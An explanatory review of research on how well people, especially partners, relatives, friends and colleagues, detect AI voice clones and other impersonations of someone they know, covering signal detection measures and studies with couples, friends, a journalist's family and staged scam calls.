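# Can people detect AI impersonations of someone they know well?

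## What it means to detect an impersonation

AI impersonation is the use of software to copy a particular person closely enough that other people mistake the copy for the person. The copy may be a voice on the telephone, a face in a video or a series of text messages. Criminals use such copies to steal. In 2019, a British energy company sent $243,000 to thieves who had imitated the voice of its parent company's chief executive, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026). In most experiments on spotting fakes, the judges have been strangers to the person imitated. Far fewer have used intimates, meaning relatives, partners, close friends and close colleagues with long everyday experience of that person. The experiments also use such different tasks that the same percentage score can reflect quite different abilities.

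A voice clone is synthetic speech that AI makes to sound like a particular person. Someone types the words and a model speaks them, using a recording of the target that can be as short as a few seconds. Sun and colleagues distinguish this from voice conversion, in which a person speaks and software changes the voice but keeps the words. A face swap uses photographs or footage of one person's face to put it onto another person's moving head. Voice clones and face swaps are both deepfakes, the usual word for audio, images or video in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. A style imitation is text that a language model writes to read as if a particular person had written it. It needs samples of that person's writing, and the most thorough attempts have used ten years of private messages. The sample limits what each kind of imitation can copy. A ten-second clip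 of a woman captures the sound of her voice, but whoever types the words has to supply her nickname for her brother and the way she would lead up to asking him for money.

### Identity and authenticity

When a man answers the phone and hears his sister, he makes an identity judgment, deciding who is speaking before he has thought about it. An authenticity judgment is a decision about whether the voice is real or made by AI. A fake can sound like his sister but also artificial, or sound like a real person but not like her.

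Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested separately whether listeners can tell who is speaking and whether a voice is real. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service. Then 304 online listeners, who weren't told that some voices were synthetic, heard pairs of clips with different words in each and said whether one person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same person" for 83% of pairs that matched a real clip with a clone of the same speaker, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners sorted single clips into real and AI-generated, and correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

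A listener can recognise the person being imitated and still notice that something is off. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of an online video creator and played it to 65 people who followed that creator's work. In their written comments, listeners often recognised the creator and also described where the voice departed from the original.

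Text imitations show the opposite failure. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had language models answer questions as one volunteer would, then asked people to rank the imitations and the volunteer's own answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer, often ranked imitations above the genuine answers. Seven acquaintances most often ranked the genuine answers first. The imitations read like plausible human messages, but to people who knew the volunteer they seemed to be written by someone else.

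Detecting an AI-generated voice is also different from detecting an impostor. A gifted mimic can fool listeners about who is speaking without using AI. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) mentions people who have lost their speech and talk through a clone of their own voice. A relative would be right to call the voice synthetic on such a call, but the caller is still the person they know.

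### Degrees of familiarity

Researchers use the word "familiar" for very different relationships. The least familiar voices are those that volunteers learned in a laboratory a few days earlier. Next are celebrities, whom people may have heard for hundreds of hours without ever talking to them, then acquaintances such as a lecturer or a colleague from another department, and finally people they are close to. At each step listeners have heard more of the voice and in more varied conditions, so that a husband, for example, has heard his wife hoarse, bored, furious, half asleep and on a bad line.

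Recognising somebody by voice requires a stored memory of that voice, as Lavan and McGettigan (2023) explain in *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, and nobody has one for a stranger. Researchers who test unfamiliar voices therefore tend to ask listeners to compare two clips, as Barrington and colleagues did. A mother on the phone has no second clip, so she compares the caller with her memory. Comparing and recognising can be impaired separately. After brain injuries, some patients could match strangers' voices but failed to recognise people they knew, and others showed the reverse. Those studies changed both the task and the familiarity of the voices, so the cause is hard to identify.

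Laboratory training is a poor substitute for that memory. In *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025), 26 adults in a brain scanner had to identify three real voices from clips they had not heard before. They correctly identified the voice of their own friend or partner 98.9% of the time, a voice they had practised on 87.6% of the time, and a voice they had met just before the scan 85.4% of the time. In the first training session, they had identified the practised voice about 95% of the time. New clips and scanner noise removed most of the practised voice's advantage over the newly met one, but barely affected recognition of the friend's or partner's voice.

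Studies that recruit people who know the target assess familiarity differently. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), in which players tried to tell a friend from an impostor in a text chat, averaged both people's ratings of the emotional intensity of their relationship on a five-point scale. Guo and colleagues required at least three years of friendship and excluded immediate relatives, which leaves out the people a criminal would call while posing as a son or daughter. Kuch and colleagues asked their online participants for the creator's real name and evidence that they had watched something in the previous three months.

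Celebrities are convenient targets for these studies because thousands of people know them, but the results have not been encouraging. In the CREST article *Synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, reported preliminary findings from 120 listeners. They identified 73% of the fakes of Linus Sebastian, a celebrity with a limited fan base, and only 63% of the fakes of Donald Trump. One listener relied on their opinion of Trump, concluding that the speaker must really be him because he seemed like an "idiot".

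It is unclear whether these results understate or overstate how well people would detect a clone of someone they know well. Lavan and colleagues give a reason for optimism. Their listeners had never heard the speakers, so they could only compare a clone with a general idea of how humans sound, and someone who knows the original voice well might find the same clone less convincing. Celebrity audiences also have a narrower kind of knowledge, because they know a public manner of speaking, which is recorded at length and gives a clone the most material to copy. But if dislike of a politician can push a listener towards answering "real", love and fear for a child could push much harder. A parent could therefore score lower than a stranger or higher than a fan.

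### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Percentage correct can also mislead, because a judge who calls everything fake catches every fake without telling fakes from genuine items. Measuring detection therefore takes two numbers. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that the judge calls fake. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine items that the judge calls fake.

Psychologists combine the two with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each clip gives the judge some impression of fakeness, strong or weak. Impressions from genuine clips form one bell curve and impressions from fakes form another of the same width, shifted towards "fake". The judge picks a threshold and calls everything above it fake. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold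 relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and it measures bias, the judge's leaning towards one answer. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(95%) is about 1.64. The formulas follow from setting the midpoint between the two peaks at zero, which puts the peak for fakes at d′/2 and the peak for genuine clips at −d′/2. The share of fakes above the threshold then gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of genuine clips above it gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

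A judge with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, and a c of 0, because the judge leans neither way. A judge with 95% hits and 50% false alarms has almost the same d′, 1.64 − 0, but a c of about −0.82. The two are about equally good at telling genuine callers from impersonators, though the second looks better if only hit rates are reported. The second judge also accuses half of all genuine callers, which in a family means hanging up on a real son half the times he calls. Since nearly all calls from a son's number are from the son, those false alarms would vastly outnumber the impersonations caught.

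Lavan and colleagues ran this analysis on clones that they made from about four minutes of each speaker's recordings. Their 50 listeners, all strangers to the speakers, labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. In the terms above, that is a hit rate of 42% and a false alarm rate of 38%. The average d′ was 0.10, not significantly different from zero. In a second experiment it was 0.13, just detectable. (Lavan and colleagues count a hit when a listener calls a human voice human, which gives the same d′ but flips the sign of c.) Listeners in both experiments leaned towards answering "human". Barrington and colleagues' averages give a d′ of roughly 0.7, which is still low but clearly better. One possible reason for the difference is that Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from every recording, and listeners say they use some of these as cues.

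False alarms also become more common when listeners hear real voices alongside more convincing fakes. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups. Listeners called 19% of the real voices fake when they were mixed with less convincing synthetic voices that had no human original, and 38% when they were mixed with clones. A person's skill at detecting fake faces is also not a reliable guide to their skill at detecting fake voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people performed above chance at both, but did not find a single general ability behind the two skills.

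### Prompted and unprompted detection

Almost every accuracy figure in this field comes from prompted detection, in which people look for a fake after being told there may be one. According to the overview in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), a large proportion of studies found that human accuracy on voice clones was between 60% and 80%. A person answering the phone needs unprompted detection, which means spotting a fake without such a warning. Barrington and colleagues make the same point about their own results, noting that their listeners gave the voices full attention and people elsewhere may not.

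The imbalance has a practical cause. Calculating d′ takes many answers to "real or fake?" from each person, about genuine items as well as fakes, but being asked even once alerts people that some items may be fake. An honest consent form can alert them even earlier. A researcher who wants an unprompted answer gets about one per volunteer, and has to ask for it indirectly.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested about a thousand British adults using a deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. One group watched five genuine clips, and 34.1% of them reported something out of the ordinary. A second group watched the deepfake among four genuine clips, with no warning, and 32.9% reported something, so adding the fake did not make people more likely to notice anything odd. Those who did report something named the deepfake second most often, after one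 of the genuine clips. A third group saw the same clips as the second after being warned that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the fake and nothing else, while 45% selected two or more videos, at least one of which had to be genuine. The warning seems to have made people more willing to call a video fake without making them much better at identifying which one was. How well they said they knew Cruise made no difference.

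Unprompted tests are even rarer among people who know each other well. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers staged scam calls within seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a clone of one partner's voice and a caller ID that the other trusted. The calls were highly persuasive. But 14 people who each took part in one staged scam are too few to give a reliable hit rate, and without genuine calls, the study could not measure a false alarm rate.

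## How people recognise the real voice of someone close

People recognise a partner's voice almost every time in a good recording, and an "um" of about half a second is usually enough. Rejecting a copy is a different task, which depends on what the listener remembers about the voice and how much a speaker can differ from that memory before the listener decides it is somebody else.

### Matching a voice to a memory

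People never say the same thing in exactly the same way twice, and they sound different when they read to a child, shout across a car park or talk through a cold. Someone who knows a speaker has to recognise all these variations as the same person, which psychologists call "telling together", and distinguish that person from others who sound similar, which they call "telling apart". Strangers are bad at telling together, and often mistake varied recordings of one speaker for several people.

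Lavan and McGettigan review the main theories of how listeners recognise people by voice. In the best-known theory, by Belin and colleagues, the brain analyses the raw sound, then the structure of the voice, and then processes words, emotion and identity along separate but connected pathways. The identity pathway leads to a "voice recognition unit", which becomes active when a known person speaks. The theory doesn't explain how the brain matches the voice it hears to a known person.

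Yizhar Lavner and colleagues, at the Technion in Israel, proposed that every listener has a prototype, an internal average of all the voices they have ever heard. In their model, when someone speaks, the listener's brain works out how that voice differs from the prototype, perhaps by being higher or creakier, and compares this pattern of differences with those stored for people the listener knows. If the heard pattern is close enough to a stored one, the listener recognises that person. Otherwise, the brain moves on to the next stored pattern. Maguinness and colleagues later added an account of learning, in which a new voice fits no stored pattern at first, but repeated encounters gradually establish one.

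Lavan and McGettigan doubt that the prototype is necessary. It is attractive mainly because it explains why people recognise unusual voices faster and more accurately. But a voice far from the average woman's is harder to recognise as a woman's, so distance from an average cannot help with every judgment about a speaker. Lavan and McGettigan suggest that listeners may compare what they hear directly with their memories of voices. Both accounts keep the threshold for how close a match must be, which is the part that matters for impersonation. If the threshold is strict, a mother may reject her own son when he has flu, and if it is loose, she may accept somebody else.

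Expectations also affect recognition. People can fail to recognise a colleague's voice when they hear it unexpectedly on holiday. A father waiting for his daughter to ring would presumably compare the caller's voice with hers first.

### Partners and the sound of "um"

Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan (2022), in *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, tested people on their partner's voice. The 16 couples had been together for at least six months, and for more than five years on average, and reported speaking to each other for about 35 hours a week. The researchers recorded each couple solving spot-the-difference puzzles over headsets from separate soundproof booths, and cut short clips from the conversations. One or two weeks later, 31 of the 32 partners took listening tests online, alone.

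Listeners first learned a stranger's voice, so that the researchers could compare a partner's voice with one learned in the laboratory. The stranger, introduced as "Anna" or "Adam", was the same sex as the partner. All the speakers had a standard southern British accent, so listeners could not identify their partner by accent. After five to ten minutes of training, listeners correctly labelled 81% of the stranger's clips.

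The first test used only fillers such as "um" and "mm", with an average length of 0.59 seconds. Listeners heard 20 from their partner, 20 from the trained voice (Anna or Adam), and 20 from another stranger whom they had heard in a single example. They chose among the three names each time, so guessing would have been right 33% of the time. They recognised their partner 91.3% of the time, the trained voice 64.4% of the time and the new voice 47.2% of the time. Most of their mistakes came from confusing the two strangers with each other.

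The couples' advantage came from knowing the person, not from the partners' voices being easier to recognise. Kanber and colleagues played the same clips to a control group, who had learned the partner's voice in the same few minutes as Anna's or Adam's. That group recognised the partner's fillers 62.7% of the time and the other trained voice's 65.2% of the time. People in the couples may well have remembered their partner's "um" from past conversations, and so only had to recognise a sound they already knew.

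### Partners with altered voices

The second test used sounds that nobody could have remembered. Kanber and colleagues took recorded sentences and changed both the pitch and the apparent length of the speaker's vocal tract, the passage from the vocal cords to the lips. A longer tract changes the voice's resonances, called formants, and makes the speaker sound larger. One step of alteration changed the pitch by two semitones and the tract length by one semitone, or about 6%, and two steps doubled both changes. The researchers always paired lower pitch with a longer tract and higher pitch with a shorter one, so the altered voices sounded more masculine or more feminine than the originals.

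Averaged over all versions, listeners recognised their partner 79.5% of the time and the trained voice 56.0% of the time. The results for each degree of alteration, combining both directions, are more informative:

| Alteration | Partner recognised | Trained voice recognised | Trained voice mistaken for partner | New voice mistaken for partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 71.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
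| One step | 87.1% | 56.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Two steps | 62.2% | 48.3% | 3.9% | 1.1% |

As the voices were altered more, listeners increasingly denied that a voice was their partner's, but they hardly ever took a stranger for their partner. Kanber and colleagues describe them as conservative about their partners' voices. The signal detection formulas in the previous section can quantify this if the answer "my partner" counts as a hit when the voice was the partner's and as a false alarm when it was not. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 5 for unaltered voices and 2.2 for the most altered ones. Meanwhile, c rises from about 0.3 to 0.8, which means listeners leaned more towards answering "not my partner".

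Listeners' threshold for accepting a voice as their partner's probably stayed about the same, since their false alarm rate rose only slightly. The alteration probably made the partner's voice too different to meet it.

The near absence of false alarms is also limited evidence that people would detect a clone, because the other voices belonged to strangers who were not trying to sound like the partner. A clone would start much closer to the real voice. Listeners had only three names to choose from, so someone who thought "that's my partner, but something has happened to the recording" had to click "My partner". The test therefore measured whom listeners thought they heard, not whether they thought the recording was authentic.

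A third test measured whether knowing a voice makes its words easier to follow. Listeners heard sentences against the chatter of four other people and reported a colour and a number from each sentence. They got 79.3% right when their partner was speaking and 79.0% when a stranger was. This surprised Kanber and colleagues because many earlier studies had found an advantage for familiar voices. They suggest that the task may have been too easy to reveal one. In one of those earlier studies, *Familiar Voices Are More Intelligible, Even if They Are Not Recognized as Familiar* (2018), Holmes, Domingo and Johnsrude tested pairs of people who had known each other for at least six months. They altered the pitch and vocal tract length of the voices, and found that familiar voices could still be easier to understand when listeners did not recognise them.

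### Lecturers, colleagues and neighbours

Stevenage, Symons and colleagues (2019), in *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*, tested 20 people who had been students or colleagues of three female lecturers and 23 people who did not know the lecturers. The lecturers each read from the children's book *Mr Tickle*, and the researchers cut the readings into 52 clips. Participants sorted the clips by speaker without knowing how many speakers there were.

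Listeners who knew the lecturers sorted the clips into 3.2 groups on average, close to the correct three. Listeners who didn't know them made 6.9 groups on average, and one heard 18 different people. Familiar listeners put an average of one clip in the wrong speaker's group, compared with ten for unfamiliar listeners. Eleven of the 20 familiar listeners sorted every clip correctly, but no unfamiliar listener did.

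One lecturer's voice differed acoustically from the other two, and unfamiliar listeners sorted her clips best. Familiar listeners did about equally well with all three, so they seem not to have needed that difference. However, just before the test, everyone had rated their familiarity with 18 members of staff, including the three lecturers, from names and photographs, which gave familiar listeners another advantage. The clips were also fairly uniform, since all three women read the same story in the same quiet room.

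Earlier sorting studies used more varied material from the television series *Orange Is the New Black* and *Breaking Bad*. People who had watched the series were better at grouping each character's clips, and with *Breaking Bad* this was true for shouted and strained lines as well as calm ones.

In a 2016 experiment, Lavan, Scott and McGettigan asked students whether pairs of sounds, drawn from vowels, deliberate laughs and spontaneous laughs, came from the same person. Some of the students knew the speakers as their lecturers. They were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell just as much as the other students' when the sounds changed from vowels to laughter. Kanber and colleagues attribute this to the limited setting in which students meet lecturers, since knowing someone's teaching voice did not prepare the students for how that person sounded when something was really funny.

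The same limit could apply at work. An employee who has spoken to a manager in hundreds of meetings but has never heard her frightened has little to compare a frightened voice with, and probably less than her husband has.

*On the Identification of Familiar Voices* (Rosenhouse, Lavner and Gath, 1995) tested voice recognition in a kibbutz in northern Israel, where everybody knows everybody. Members heard recordings of 20 other men from the kibbutz and chose each speaker from a list of 28 names. They named the right man 60% of the time from the Hebrew for "good morning" and 29% of the time from a single vowel, ranging from 38% for "a" to 17% for "u". Accuracy for "good morning" ranged from 11% for one speaker to 100% for another. The men whom everyone recognised from every sound had unusual voices.

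These scores are far below those of the couples, but the task was harder. The couples had three options, one of which was the person they knew best, while the kibbutz members had to find one neighbour among 28. Rosenhouse and colleagues considered 60% high compared with earlier work. They cite *The Ability of Listeners to Identify Voices* (Ladefoged and Ladefoged, 1980), in which one listener tried to pick out 29 people he knew from a sample of 52 voices.

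When the kibbutz members made errors, they mostly failed to name anyone. They mistook certain speakers for other people in only three cases. Like the couples, they were more likely to fail to recognise a voice they knew than to mistake it for someone else's.

In a later experiment with kibbutz members, published in 2000, Lavner and colleagues altered vowels that listeners had already identified correctly. Shifting the formants reduced recognition the most, but the effect of each change varied from speaker to speaker.

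Lavner, Rosenhouse and Gath (1999), in *The prototype model in speaker identification*, found that the most important features overall were pitch, the third and fourth formants, and the way the vocal cords close in each cycle of vibration, but that different listeners relied on different sets of features. A copy that reproduces the features one relative listens for could therefore still sound wrong to another.

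### What the memory contains

People who have heard a voice many times may remember an average of it, without the variations of particular moments. Fontaine, Love and Latinus (2017) tested this idea in *Familiarity and Voice Representation* by using software to merge up to six vowels from one speaker into a single artificial vowel. Thirteen French listeners then tried to identify the speakers, who were either three women whose voices they had learned over about six days or three French public figures.

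Listeners recognised the public figures faster and more accurately as more vowels went into the blend, but this did not happen with the trained voices. Fontaine and colleagues conclude that an average captures what is distinctive about a well-known speaker. The result is also a reason to worry about copies, because listeners recognised an artificial sound that the speaker never made more easily than a vowel the speaker had uttered. However, the listeners knew the public figures only as celebrities, and 13 people is a small group.

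The brain scans in the previous section suggest that an average is only part of the memory of a voice. Kanber and colleagues asked listeners who was speaking and recorded the pattern of brain activity that each clip produced. They then measured how much the patterns differed between clips, allowing for differences in the sound itself.

Kanber and colleagues found that clips of a friend's or partner's voice, which listeners had known for seven years on average, produced brain activity that varied more from clip to clip than clips of the trained or newly met voice did. They had expected similar activity across clips of the familiar voice, as would happen if the brain reduced it to one fixed pattern. They argue that the brain stores details of how a familiar voice varies as well as an average or other general pattern of it. Some of the differences appeared in regions that respond to faces and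 to people in general, perhaps because listeners were also working out the speaker's mood or intentions. The scans cannot show what information each pattern contained.

### Does familiarity make listeners stricter or more forgiving?

Before testing altered voices, Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan had no clear prediction about how familiarity would affect people's tolerance for changes to a voice. Someone who knows a partner's voice well might accept larger changes, because they have heard it in so many conditions, or only smaller ones, because they know exactly what it should sound like. If the first is true of clones, a wife who has heard her husband hoarse, exhausted and in tears could put a clone's flaws down to a bad day. If the second is true, she would notice flaws that a stranger would miss.

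The couples' results are the best evidence that listeners are strict about what they accept as a familiar voice. Recognition of the partner's voice fell significantly with every step of alteration, while recognition of the trained voice changed much less. Part of this difference arises because the partner's voice started at 99% and had more room to fall than the trained voice, which started at 71%. But listeners were clearly sensitive to changes in their partner's voice, and they rejected it more than a third of the time when its pitch was altered by four semitones and its vocal tract length by two. The kibbutz members tended to name nobody when they were unsure, which also suggests strictness.

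In the same test, however, listeners still chose their partner 62% of the time at two steps of alteration, even though the partner could not physically have produced some of the altered voices. Kanber and colleagues suggest that when pitch and resonance are wrong, people rely on other cues, such as how fast someone speaks or how they pronounce particular sounds. Listeners could therefore also accept a clone that copied those habits but got the pitch and resonance wrong.

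People who know a voice still judge identity partly by how alike two recordings sound. Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues (2021), in *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, played pairs of *Breaking Bad* clips to 59 people who had watched the series and 62 who had not. Both groups were more likely to answer "same person" when the clips were acoustically similar, and they used this similarity in the same way. They differed only in a separate sorting task, where listeners could replay and rearrange the clips. A good voice clone is designed to sound like its target, so this reliance on similarity should help an impostor, though the study tested it only with viewers of a television series.

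The two possibilities are compatible if familiarity teaches people the particular ways in which a voice changes. Pitch rises and falls all day, whereas an adult's vocal tract stays nearly the same length. A listener who has learned this could still recognise a voice after a large change in pitch but reject it after a small change in resonance. In the kibbutz study, shifting the formants impaired recognition the most, which fits this idea. So does earlier work in which people comparing strangers' voices tolerated smaller changes in tract length than in pitch. The study of couples cannot settle the question because the researchers always altered both features together.

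None of these experiments tested how people respond to a partner or parent who is hoarse, ill or crying. The closest evidence comes from lecturers' laughter and shouted television lines, and the listeners knew those speakers much less well. If the idea is right, people should be most likely to miss a clone's flaws when the flaws resemble something the real person does. For example, if a son's voice often goes flat when he is tired, his parents could put a clone's flat intonation down to tiredness, but they could not explain slightly wrong vowels in every sentence that way.

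## Cloned voices tested on people who know the speaker

Few researchers have played voice clones to people who know the speaker, and most of them used the voices of celebrities or lecturers, or voices that volunteers had learned in a laboratory. The evidence closest to a family's situation comes from an experiment with pairs of friends and a journalist's informal test on his relatives. In both, people close to the speaker seem to have noticed things that strangers missed. But the friends rated their impressions of the voices, and the journalist tested only six relatives.

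### What strangers hear

In the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, strangers mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80% of the time and correctly labelled voices as real or AI-generated a little over 60% of the time. The researchers made each clone from the speaker's answers to two prompts, and listeners heard clips averaging about five seconds. Accuracy varied a lot between listeners. When comparing a real clip with a clone of the same speaker, 27% answered "same person" every time. In the test of whether a voice was real, 21% did no better than chance on the clones.

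Clones of different speakers also sounded distinct. The median listener always answered "same person" when both clips were clones of one person, and never did when they were clones of two different people.

Listeners were better at telling real voices from AI when the clips were longer and when the speaker was answering an open question instead of reading a sentence aloud. Text-to-speech software works from a transcript, so it has to generate the pauses and changes of pace that people naturally make while thinking up an answer.

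People's difficulty is largely specific to clones. In a second experiment by Lavan and colleagues, 50 listeners heard real voices mixed with clones and with synthetic voices that weren't copies of anyone. Their d′ was 2.93 for the generic voices (excellent) and 0.13 for the clones (near chance). Some clones sounded more real than recordings of the people they copied and others sounded much less real, although each comparison used only one short sentence per voice. A family's chances of noticing a clone may therefore depend partly on whose voice it is.

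Strangers do no better on scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners each judged 16 clips from simulated scam calls. They were right 37.5% of the time, and their d′, a measure of how well they told AI voices from real ones, was about zero.

### Friends

In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded pairs of adults who knew each other and cloned both voices. Forty-seven of these people listened to recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's, and rated how trustworthy, attractive, competent and dominant each one sounded. Forty-seven people who did not know the speakers also rated the voices.

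The strangers tended to rate the clones above the recordings. The people who knew the speakers rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best about the same. Both groups judged the same speakers, so the most likely explanation is that the friends remembered how the speakers really sound.

Rosi and colleagues suggest that strangers liked the clones because voice models shift a speaker's accent and style towards a common standard that most people prefer. Unlike a stranger, a woman's best friend could tell that her clone's vowels were more southern than her own Yorkshire ones, and would hear the change as a loss.

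These ratings can't be converted into a hit rate, because a listener might find a friend's clone slightly cold and still believe it was a real recording made on a bad day. Rosi and McGettigan also co-wrote the paper by Lavan and colleagues, which cites the friends experiment as evidence that listeners' accuracy can fall close to chance on some synthetic voices, but that claim does not distinguish friends from strangers.

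The friends' advantage may also shrink as clones improve. Friends rated a clone higher on every trait, including trustworthiness, the more closely they thought it resembled the speaker.

### A journalist's family

The journalist Timothy Lee tested his relatives in 2023 and described the results in *I cloned my voice with AI*, published in Understanding AI. He trained a commercial service on 30 minutes of himself reading aloud. He recorded 12 paragraphs from one of his articles, seven in his real voice and five generated by the clone, and asked people which were which.

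Lee's wife, sister, brother and mother-in-law got all 12 right. His father got ten, and his mother got five. She thought every paragraph sounded like him, and what she took for signs of computer-generated audio misled her. The six relatives were right 88% of the time, while people online who did not know Lee well were right 54% of the time. Someone guessing at random would get all 12 right about once in 4,000 attempts, so the four perfect scores are unlikely to be luck.

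A friend from graduate school who had not seen Lee for years was wrong about 11 of the 12 paragraphs, and a former employee was wrong about ten. Random guessing would produce 11 or more errors only about once in 300 attempts, so these listeners probably heard two kinds of voice but mixed up which was which. One anonymous listener, who was wrong about all 12, thought the AI voices sounded like "a mopey person with a cold", but was describing Lee's real voice. Listeners have to remember which voice is the real person's as well as hear a difference, and Lee's wife and siblings evidently did both.

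The test was much easier than a phone call because the relatives knew that some paragraphs were fake and could compare real and cloned paragraphs of the same article within one recording. The result for Lee's mother also shows that close relatives can perform very differently from one another, even when they have known the speaker all his life.

### A professor's students and colleagues

For *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), Barnekow, Binder and colleagues cloned the voice of a professor at their own university. They trained their model on about three hours of his speech, half from online lectures and half from a professional recording. They asked 102 people to judge ten real clips and eleven fakes. The fakes included sentences he had never said, such as a request to enter an A+ as a grade. The researchers had recorded the real clips with a professional microphone,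 so they added noise, echo and other distortions to keep sound quality from revealing which clips were real.

| Listeners | Number | Fakes detected | All clips correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew him only from online lectures | 19 | 55% | 57% |
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | 63% | 67% |
| Colleagues and other faculty members | 17 | 27% | 38% |
| Other people, about two-thirds of whom did not know his voice | 52 | 27% | 33% |

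The colleagues detected no more fakes than a group of mostly strangers. This is the most worrying result for workplaces, where a criminal might pose as a manager. But it is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't help, because the students also knew the professor and detected about twice as many fakes.

Barnekow and colleagues offer several explanations for the students' better results. The students were younger and probably had better hearing, they were more motivated, they worked with computers, and some may have ignored the request to listen to each clip only once. Two of these are less likely given the overview in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, which reports that several studies found no benefit from a computing education in detecting voice clones, and one found no benefit from replaying clips. Age is a more likely explanation, since the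 professor's colleagues were between 29 and 64 and the students were between 18 and 31. The students may also have been more used to the professor's lecturing voice, which the model had learned to copy.

The percentages also look lower than they would if listeners had only chosen between real and fake. Listeners could answer "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" or "no idea". Barnekow and colleagues excluded the "no idea" answers and gave the two "rather" answers half weight. If a hesitant correct answer earned half a point, a listener who always chose the right side but was never sure would score only 50%, so a score of 27% may reflect hesitation as much as error.

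### Colleagues on a video call

In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) used a cloned voice in a conversation. They invited 14 students from their own computer science department to a Zoom interview, supposedly about speech recognition and privacy. Two researchers joined the call with their cameras off. One asked questions normally, and the other played recordings of a clone of their own voice, made from less than five minutes of speech, through the microphone.

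The cloned voice asked how often the student used speech recognition, then asked them to visit a website, and finally asked for their student ID number. All 14 students complied without hesitation. Seven had not known the cloned researcher's voice before the call, and the other seven rated it from "slightly" to "extremely" familiar. Wenger and colleagues found no difference between the two groups' responses. One student said afterwards that the voice had seemed strange, but that they had gone along with it because they trusted both interviewers. Another thought that commenting on the voice would have been an insult.

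The researchers told ten of the students beforehand that the cloned interviewer was feeling unwell and would speak only occasionally. After the researchers revealed the deception, four students said they had thought something was "off" about the voice, and none of them had heard this excuse. If the excuse had made no difference, that split would have occurred by chance about one time in a thousand. This fits the idea in the previous section that people overlook a clone's flaws when the flaws resemble something the real person's voice might do.

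The clone was poor by later standards, and the excuse was meant partly to cover for that. Still, the experiment suggests that familiarity does little to help listeners detect a clone if they have no reason to question the voice. Only two of the students rated the cloned voice as very or extremely familiar, so it is much weaker evidence about close friends. The students also had reasons for trust besides the voice, such as the invitation arriving through their department's own channels and a real person being on the call.

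### A lecturer's voice in an animated character

Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*, tested whether people's impressions of a speaker transfer to a character that uses a clone of the speaker's voice. First, 17 students rated their lecturer's personality from memory. They then watched short videos of an animated character that spoke once with a clone of the lecturer's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's, and rated the character.

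When the character used the lecturer's voice, the students' ratings of its likability and agreeableness were closer to their ratings of the lecturer. The voice had no such effect on ratings of competence or the other personality traits. In written comments, the students described the lecturer as knowledgeable and likeable, but described the character with the lecturer's voice as competent and emotionally restrained. The character's stiff animation, which many students criticised, may partly explain why it seemed restrained.

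Kuch and colleagues also asked the 65 followers of online video creators for written comments. Many found both the creator's clone and the stranger's clone artificial or monotonous, but slightly more described the stranger's clone as natural or expressive than the creator's. The followers may have been comparing the creator's clone with their memory of the real voice, or the stranger's clone may simply have been better. Nobody in either study had to decide whether a voice was real, and everybody could see that they were watching an animated character.

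### Famous voices

Researchers often cite Wenger and colleagues for the claim that people detect fakes of familiar voices 80% of the time and fakes of unfamiliar voices 50% of the time. The figures come from an online survey in which 200 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The familiar voices were Donald Trump's and Michelle Obama's.

| Speaker | Answers when one clip was real and the other was a fake of the same speaker | Answers when both clips were real and from the same speaker |
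|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 17% "same", 33% "not sure", 50% "different" | 91% "same", 9% "not sure", 0% "different" |
| Strangers heard for 30 to 120 seconds beforehand | 19% "same", 31% "not sure", 50% "different" | 70% "same", 18% "not sure", 13% "different" |
| Trump and Obama | 4% "same", 16% "not sure", 80% "different" | 76% "same", 17% "not sure", 7% "different" |

The 80% is therefore the share of answers in which listeners said that a real clip and a fake of Trump or Obama came from different people. It measures how badly the clones copied their voices, but does not show that listeners recognised the fakes as AI. Hearing a stranger's voice for up to two minutes beforehand did not change how often people rejected the fakes.

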